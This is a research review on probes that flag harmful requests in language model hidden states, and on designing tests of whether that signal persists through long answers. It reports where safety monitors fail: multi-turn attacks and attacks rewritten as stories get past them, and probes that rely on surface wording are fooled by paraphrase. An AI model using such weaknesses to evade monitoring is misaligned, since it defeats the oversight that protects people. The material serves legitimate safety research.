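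Some of the differences come from only a few cases. Most of the miss rates are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, in which 3.03% would be seven misses and 0.4% would be one. The false alarm rates are consistent with 63 false alarms for MultiMax and 10 for the ten-token windows among the 812 long harmless prompts that the paper lists.

Training on long prompts also solved the problem for the attention probe, but it took 22 times the resources. No probe was reliable in every test. The ten-token probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes only on what the user sends, not on partly generated answers. Their results therefore cover the effect of harmless text around a request, but not how detection changes as an answer gets longer.

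### A sliding window during generation

Anthropic built a probe for that purpose, as part of a system that screens conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4 from all layers at once. It produces a score $z_t$ at every token, and during training a sliding window averages the last 16 scores:

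$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Each training exchange has one label for the entire request and answer, although the probe has to make a prediction at every token. This causes a problem when a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same harmless text. An ordinary training objective would push the probe towards 50% throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each position by

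$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}.$$

A position with a score of 4 has about 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe incurs almost no penalty for a low score during the harmless opening of a harmful exchange if it gives a high score somewhere in that exchange. A single high score in a harmless exchange, however, incurs a large penalty.

This suits a monitor that has to act as soon as harmful text appears, but it makes the probe a poor measure of persistence. A low score on the 200th token of an answer does not show that the model has stopped representing the request as harmful, because training did not require the probe to detect this before the text itself became harmful.

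Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens, in which people had tried to obtain dangerous information. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. More succeeded when they left out the sliding window or the weighting, or used fewer layers. An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, so the result does not show how the score changed over the course of an exchange.

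In the production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a separate language model classifier. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system and found one serious vulnerability.

Google's and Anthropic's probes both average over short windows, which limits the influence of single tokens. Google's probe reads one layer and only the user's input, then takes the maximum of the window averages. Anthropic's probe reads all layers and continues through the answer, where it replaces the sliding window with a moving average that takes less memory. The companies tested different kinds of harm, so their error rates are not comparable.

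In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), He, Sel and colleagues compared versions of both designs on open models. They argue that both still rely too much on a few high-scoring tokens, so technical terms in harmless biology discussions cause false alarms. Their training method averages the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and penalises uneven scores in harmless exchanges. From a baseline AUROC of 97.40%, it closed 31.2% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, which implies an AUROC of about 98.2%. Because the windows can overlap, all eight can fall within 23 tokens, so the method does not require evidence from separate parts of a conversation.

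### When the last token is enough

Pooling helped most in long reasoning traces. Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared three ways of combining hidden states from the prompt and the reasoning to predict a harmful answer. Averaged over seven models and four kinds of training data, the AUROC was 72.0% for the last token, 91.3% for the mean and 92.5% for the maximum. The last token did worst in all 28 combinations of model and training data. McKenzie and colleagues also found that last-token probes consistently did poorly at recognising high-stakes conversations, where the evidence may be spread over the whole text.

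In short texts, probes can work best when they read only the last token. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.952 for this method on texts of at most 512 tokens, compared with 0.853 for averaging over all tokens and 0.885 for taking the maximum. Averaging over only the response gave 0.932, so most of the loss from averaging came from including the prompt.

Better detection through pooling is not evidence that the representation of harm persists, because a pooled score can rely on much earlier tokens. In the reasoning study, the pooled maximum at any point is taken over all tokens since the start of the prompt. It could therefore predict a harmful answer from the request alone, even if none of the reasoning tokens encoded the harm.

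The pooling rule determines what a researcher would report. For example, suppose a request has 50 tokens that each score 4, and the model then writes 500 tokens whose scores drop to 0, drop to 1 or stay at 4.

| Reading after 500 generated tokens | Scores drop to 0 | Scores drop to 1 | Scores stay at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.36 | 1.27 | 4 |
| Maximum of all tokens | 4 | 4 | 4 |
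| Moving average with weight 0.1 on the newest token | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The maximum is the same in all three cases, so it would show perfect persistence even if the signal had disappeared right after the request. If the scores drop to 0 right after the request, the mean still declines gradually, from 2 after 50 generated tokens to 0.36 after 500, which would look like slow forgetting. The moving average also adds a gradual decline, because the weight it gives earlier scores halves about every seven tokens, but after a few dozen tokens it reflects only recent text. Pooling within a short window of generated tokens would reduce the noise of a single reading without including scores from the request.

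## Designing a test that separates decay from measurement error

Pooling, wording, answer length, readout position and the way the data are split can each make a harmfulness score fall when the model's representation has not changed, or hide a fall when it has. A test of persistence should therefore hold these constant and vary only the request's intent and the generation depth. One such test would have six steps.

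1. Write 200 pairs of requests that share as much wording as possible but differ in intent, such as how to open a neighbour's lock in secret and how to open one's own.
2. Place the same answer of 1,024 tokens after both requests in a pair, once with harmless text and once with harmful text. Then repeat the test on answers that the model writes itself.
3. Read hidden states at fixed depths that double each time, from token 16 to token 1,024.
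4. Train a new probe at each depth, and also apply the probe from the first depth unchanged.
5. Keep both requests in a pair, with all their readings, together in either the training data or the test data.
6. Calculate margins of error by resampling whole pairs.

### The same text after two requests

If two requests lead to different answers, later hidden states may differ only because they follow different words. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, avoided this problem by placing the same human-written passage $c$ after two prompts, $x$ and $x'$. The offset between the hidden states at token $t$ of the passage,

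$$\Delta(t) = h(x' \circ c,\, t) - h(x \circ c,\, t),$$

can then come only from the prompts. (The symbol $\circ$ joins a prompt to the passage.)

In trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, the offset shrank roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 beyond the first layers. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, about 8% of the offset at token 16 remains at token 1,024. Hidden states varied about as much from passage to passage at late tokens as at early ones, so the shrinking offset made the prompts harder to tell apart. The offset was larger between two unrelated sentences than between two that differed in one word, but it shrank at nearly the same rate.

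Dilution alone would cause some decline. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly across all tokens so far, it gives a 50-token prompt half of its attention at the 50th token after the prompt and 9% at the 500th.

Xiang's prompts did not differ in harmfulness, the models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the passages were unrelated to the prompts. A model answering a request probably draws on the prompt more often than one processing an unrelated passage. Still, the result is a reason to expect some real decay, and the same method would work for matched harmful and harmless requests.

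### Crossing the request with the answer

A harmless passage after both requests shows whether the difference in intent survives harmless text. Adding a harmful passage shows how much of the score comes from new harmful text. Let $s_{ra}$ be the average score at some depth, where $r$ is 1 for a harmful request and $a$ is 1 for a harmful answer. The contributions of the request and the answer are

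$$R = \tfrac12\big[(s_{11}-s_{01}) + (s_{10}-s_{00})\big], \qquad A = \tfrac12\big[(s_{11}-s_{10}) + (s_{01}-s_{00})\big].$$

For example, the average scores at token 500 might be:

| | Harmful answer | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 5 | 2 |
| Harmless request | 4 | 1 |

Here the request contributes 1 and the answer contributes 3. A study without the mixed cases would measure only the 5 and the 1, a gap of 4. If the gap was also 4 before the answer began, when all of it came from the request, the study would report perfect persistence even though the request's contribution had fallen by three quarters.

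Replayed text can fill all four cells of the table, but a model's own answers rarely do. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected answers from seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to about 6,000 prompts, and only 3.66% were harmful. The rate for Qwen2.5-14B was 1.5%, or about 90 answers. Wang and colleagues had even fewer harmful answers from Qwen in their ForeSight test.

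The models also failed on different prompts. Of the 509 prompts that led at least one model to give a harmful answer, only 18 did so for all seven. Comparing model families on their own harmful answers would therefore mostly mean comparing answers to different requests.

Mishra and colleagues found that the prompt's label matched the answer's label in only 50.46% of cases. That figure may exaggerate how often harmful requests get harmless answers, because in two of the three sources of malicious prompts, "malicious" meant an attempt to override the model's instructions.

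### Answers that end early

A model's own answers also differ in length, and the short ones are missing from the later readings. Imagine 200 harmful requests. The model refuses 160 of them in a sentence or two, with a score of 5 at every token, and answers the other 40 at length, with a score of 2 at every token. The average at the start is

$$\frac{160 \times 5 + 40 \times 2}{200} = 4.4.$$

By token 500, the refusals have ended and only the 40 long answers remain, so the average is 2. The curve has fallen by more than half because of survivorship. The later readings come from a different group of answers, and no answer's score changed.

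Survivorship can also hide a decline. If 80% of the responses are refusals that score 2 and end early, and each long answer falls from 5 to 3, the average rises from 2.6 to 3 once only the long answers remain.

One remedy is to include only answers that reach the last readout position, so that every depth uses the same group. In the first example, the curve would then be flat at 2. The harmless comparison group needs the same rule, because short harmless answers drop out too. But the result then applies only to long answers, and a model that answers a harmful request at length has usually complied. Forcing a refusal to continue past its natural end would keep it in the sample, but the extra text could be unlike anything the model normally writes. Replayed answers of equal length avoid the problem, which is another reason to start with them.

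### Positions and probes

The test should measure depth in tokens, not as a fraction of each answer's length. Xiang averaged hidden states over the 16 tokens up to each readout point, which reduces the influence of individual words. Assigning each average to the end of its window instead of the middle raised the estimated $\alpha$ by 0.05 to 0.10, so this choice can change the apparent rate of decay. A second set of readings at an inserted assistant header would show whether the model can still infer the intent when the header prompts it to.

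The probes at each depth need the same number of training pairs, or differences in accuracy may only reflect the amount of data. If both the frozen and the refitted probes become less accurate, measuring the gap between the groups and the spread within each group can help show whether the gap has shrunk or the noise has grown.

The angle between two probes is a poor measure of change in a model. Pooling alone can turn a direction by 73 degrees, and so can a change in the training questions, though by less. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained each of their probes five times on overlapping sets of questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two least similar versions of a probe typically had a cosine of 0.82, or an angle of about 35 degrees. The hidden states came from the same layer and the same kind of token, so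 this angle did not reflect a change in the model. For the difference between group averages, the corresponding cosine was 0.99, or about 8 degrees. The difference between averages is therefore better for measuring rotation, even if a trained probe is the better detector.

A refitted linear probe can also miss part of a surviving difference, because it uses a single direction for all texts. In Xiang's trained models, the direction of the offset came to depend on the text, and the part shared by every passage shrank faster than the offset as a whole.

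### Splitting by request

Hidden states from the same answer resemble each other, so if an answer's tokens are split between the training and test data, a probe can predict the label from the topic without detecting harmfulness. Mehrafarin and Konstas prevented this by dividing their questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four. In a test with matched requests, both members of a pair should be in the same group. Researchers should also choose the layer and the probe's settings without using the test group.

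The same resemblance makes margins of error too narrow if they treat every token as a separate observation. For $n$ requests with $m$ readings each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between readings from the same request, the effective number of observations for an average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 200 requests, 20 readings each and a correlation of 0.5 between readings from the same request, the 4,000 hidden states provide about as much information as 381 independent ones. Margins of error calculated as if every token were independent would be too narrow by a factor of 3.2.

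The researcher draws 200 whole pairs at random with replacement, recalculates the entire curve, and records the change between the first and last depths. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the range of recorded changes shows whether an apparent decline is larger than the variation between requests. Separate margins of error at the two depths would not show this.

### Shortcuts in the wording

A probe may identify harmful requests from their vocabulary alone. In the LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace fitted directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 points in the training of Olmo 3 7B. The harmful and harmless prompts came from two different collections. Near initialisation, the directions already separated new prompts from the same collections with an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so words typical of each group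 can be enough to distinguish them.

Maruyama and Pace then had a language model reword the test prompts with different vocabulary but the same meaning. For some kinds of harm, the early AUROC fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy violations, it stayed near its maximum even at initialisation, so the new wording must have left other clues.

A stricter comparison used harmless prompts with the same sentence structure as the harmful ones. The AUROC started near chance and rose as the model trained, as expected for a learned representation. When the harmless prompts also had new phrasing, the early scores were high again, which suggests that sentence structure can also be a shortcut.

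Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) created these matched prompts for *False Sense of Security*, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes that had scored over 98% on ordinary test data classified only 8% to 37% of the altered prompts as harmless. After paraphrasing removed the typical form of a harmful request, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was nearly as accurate as the probes on the ordinary data, at 84% to 100%.

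The researchers conclude that such probes learn surface patterns and not the meaning of harmfulness. Their results show that these probes relied on surface patterns, but don't rule out a better representation in the models, because the training data never penalised the probes for using those patterns. A probe trained on pairs of harmful and harmless texts with the same surface patterns would have to use other information to tell them apart.

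Surface patterns can also last a long time. Xiang found that, beyond the first layers, differences between prompts faded more slowly in untrained networks than in trained ones. A one-character change to the prompt was still linearly decodable 512 tokens later in an untrained Qwen model, but not in the trained one. A signal that lasts 500 tokens may therefore have nothing to do with meaning. Running the whole test on a randomly initialised copy of the model would show how much persistence comes from the architecture alone.

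### Shuffled labels, text baselines and control tasks

Training the same probes on shuffled labels can reveal a flaw in the procedure, such as tokens from one answer appearing in both the training and test data, but only if all tokens from a request keep the same label. A probe can then memorise the requests and score above chance, which exposes the leak. If each token gets its own random label, memorising requests does not help, so the score stays near chance and the leak goes unnoticed. In matched data, the simplest way to shuffle is to swap the two labels in a random half of the pairs.

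Text-only baselines show whether a hidden state improves predictions beyond what the visible words allow. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with classifiers based on word frequencies and other features of the prompt. The probe beat the word-frequency classifier by 7.4 percentage points at predicting whether a model would refuse or invent an answer. It beat the best baseline by only 2.4 points at predicting whether an answer would be correct, which was within the noise.

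A persistence test needs a baseline classifier that reads only the answer so far. A classifier that also reads the request could identify the request's intent at any depth, even if no late hidden state encoded it. If the same passage follows both a harmful request and a harmless one, an answer-only classifier cannot do better than chance. But when the model writes its own answers, the text can reveal a lot about the intent. Mishra and colleagues trained five text classifiers on prompts with complete answers. After 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full performance on a measure that combines precision and recall.

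Comparing cases within a pair removes further clues, such as topic. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. Early in the reasoning, the probes added little to a baseline that included question difficulty when tested across different questions, but they could still separate two answers to the same question. For harmfulness, the equivalent measure is the share of matched pairs in which the harmful request scores higher. Topic cannot inflate this share, because both requests in a pair have the same topic.

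*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes another check, a control task that gives each word an arbitrary label, so a probe should succeed only by memorising the labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the idea to positions. Their probes predicted whether a hidden state from a reasoning chain would lead the model to the right answer if inserted into another prompt. States from early positions did so more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. In Llama-3.1-8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836. Control probes scored 0.615 with a fixed random label for each position and 0.552 with the real labels shuffled within each position. A harmfulness probe trained on all depths together could use the same shortcut if the share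 of harmful cases changed with depth, as it would when refusals end early.

Selectivity is also an imperfect measure, because accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a random model. A change in selectivity between token 16 and token 1,024 might therefore mean only that the hidden states had become easier or harder to memorise.

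### Slopes, half-lives and floors

The simplest summary of a curve is its slope, the average change per token, but it misleads when a decline levels off.

A half-life describes a decline that slows down. If $G(t)$ is the gap between the average scores for harmful and harmless requests at depth $t$, then

$$G(t) = c + (G_0 - c)\,2^{-t/H},$$

where $G_0$ is the initial gap, $c$ is the floor and $H$ is the number of tokens in which the part above the floor halves. If $c$ is zero, the signal eventually disappears. If $c$ is positive, some of it remains however long the answer becomes.

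Leaving out the floor can make predictions of the later gap very wrong. If the gap starts at 4 and decays toward a floor of 2 with a half-life of 100 tokens, it is 3 at token 100 and about 2 at token 800. A curve without a floor, fitted to the readings at tokens 0 and 100, has a half-life of 241 tokens and predicts a gap of 0.4 at token 800.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) compares decay curves fitted with and without a floor for a trait passed from one language model to the next over ten generations. A probe's score for the trait fell by 0.032 per generation in the first half of the series and by 0.009 in the second. Each step is a new model rather than a new token, so the result is not evidence about decay during an answer, but testing for that decay involves the same choice between curves.

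A slowing decline doesn't prove that there is a floor, because the power law in Xiang's measurements also slows but has no floor and no fixed half-life. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, an offset at token 16 halves by token 51, but one at token 500 doesn't halve until about token 1,590. Over a few hundred tokens, this slow decline can look like a plateau. Measuring at depths that double each time makes the two easier to distinguish, because a power law falls by the same proportion at each doubling, while a curve with a floor eventually stops falling.

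### The longest run above a harmless threshold

Another summary is the longest unbroken run of readings above a threshold that harmless cases rarely exceed. It gives a value for each answer, whereas a fitted curve usually describes an average over many answers.

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to refusal signals in diffusion language models. These models start with an answer of all blanks and fill them in over many denoising steps, not necessarily from left to right. At each step, the researchers added up the probabilities the model gave to a set of refusal words at each of the first 16 positions. They measured how long each position's total stayed above a threshold set using harmless prompts before the model settled on a word there.

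| Model | Average longest run, safe answers | Average longest run, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 21.28 steps | 7.41 steps |
| Dream | 18.77 steps | 4.86 steps |

Refusal words were the top candidate at some point in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers and in all of its safe ones, so the signal's duration separated the two groups much better than its presence. Duration was counted in denoising steps, however. The model recomputes its predictions for the same positions at every step, so a run of 21 steps does not mean that a signal lasted through 21 tokens of new text. The measure also tracks refusal words rather than harmfulness. Most of LLaDA's safe answers were stock refusals, so a long run of high probability for refusal words is nearly part of the outcome it seems to explain.

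The longest run of tokens above the threshold would be sensitive to single noisy readings. If a score dips below the threshold only at token 250 of 500, the longest run is 250 tokens. Averaging over a short window reduces this problem, and the share of tokens above the threshold is a useful second measure. Longer answers also have more room for long runs, so comparing longest runs again requires answers of equal length.

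### Causal tests at late positions

None of these measures shows whether the model uses the signal. To test this late in an answer, researchers have to change the hidden states at that point. They could leave the first 500 tokens alone, intervene only on later ones, and compare the effect with that of a change of the same size in a random direction. They could then insert a header to give the model an opportunity to refuse.

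Intervening early in a generation cannot replace this test, because the generated text may carry the effect forward. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models for only a few tokens, starting at the end of the prompt. Steering a single token often produced much of the effect of steering every token. In one example, the model wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Brief steering even affected the format of a final answer after long reasoning. Zhu and Zhu note that their experiments cannot distinguish a lasting internal state from an effect carried by the generated words. Giving the steered text to an unsteered copy of the model would help distinguish the two. If the copy continues in the same way, the words are enough to explain the effect.

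Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, compared a single addition of a harm direction with repeated additions. They studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages with layers numbered 0 to 18. They fitted the direction to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, added it at layer 10 in a single pass through the model and estimated at each later layer how strongly the model favoured refusal words:

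| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the log-probability of refusal words | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

Kompella and Mahajan say the effect fades within about two layers, although most of the loss in these figures comes after layer 12. None of it remained at the output. This fading occurs between layers at a single token, so it is not evidence that a harm signal fades from one token to the next.

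Adding the same direction at every decoding step made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests that it had otherwise answered, with a margin of error from 50% to 78%. It refused only 4% of the harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same length made it refuse about 13% of the harmful requests. In a separate comparison, steering at layer 8 restored 93% of refusals, compared with only 29% at layer 14.

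So the model can turn a harm signal into a refusal while it generates, if the signal is available in the earlier layers. The experiment does not show that the signal must be present at every step. The single-pass test measured word probabilities at one position, whereas the repeated test counted complete answers, so the two results are not directly comparable. Repeated additions can also build on each other because, as *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) explains, each change spreads to later layers and later tokens.

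Kompella and Mahajan's experiment does not show whether the model's own representation persists, because they renewed the direction at every step. The signal would have been available even if that representation had vanished after the first token. They did not repeat this part of the study when they checked a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Removing a signal is a better test of whether the model relies on it, but removing a single direction is not enough. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction that a probe had found in small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets. A new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case checked. If a hidden state contains the same value twice, as in $h = (y, y)$, and the original probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy disables the probe but leaves the second copy readable. The model's behaviour may then collapse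 or stay the same depending on which copy it uses, so neither result shows whether it needed the information.

Jiang instead removed one direction after another until no linear probe could do better than chance, then deleted all of them together while the model ran. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, but less than 3% when the same number of random directions was deleted. To test harmfulness this way, researchers could delete the directions only after token 500 of an answer to a harmful request. If the model then refused less often at an inserted header than it did after a random deletion of the same size, it must have been using harmfulness information that was still in its hidden states that far into the answer. The test should use the harmless passage from the second step as the answer, because harmful words in the answer could otherwise supply that information.
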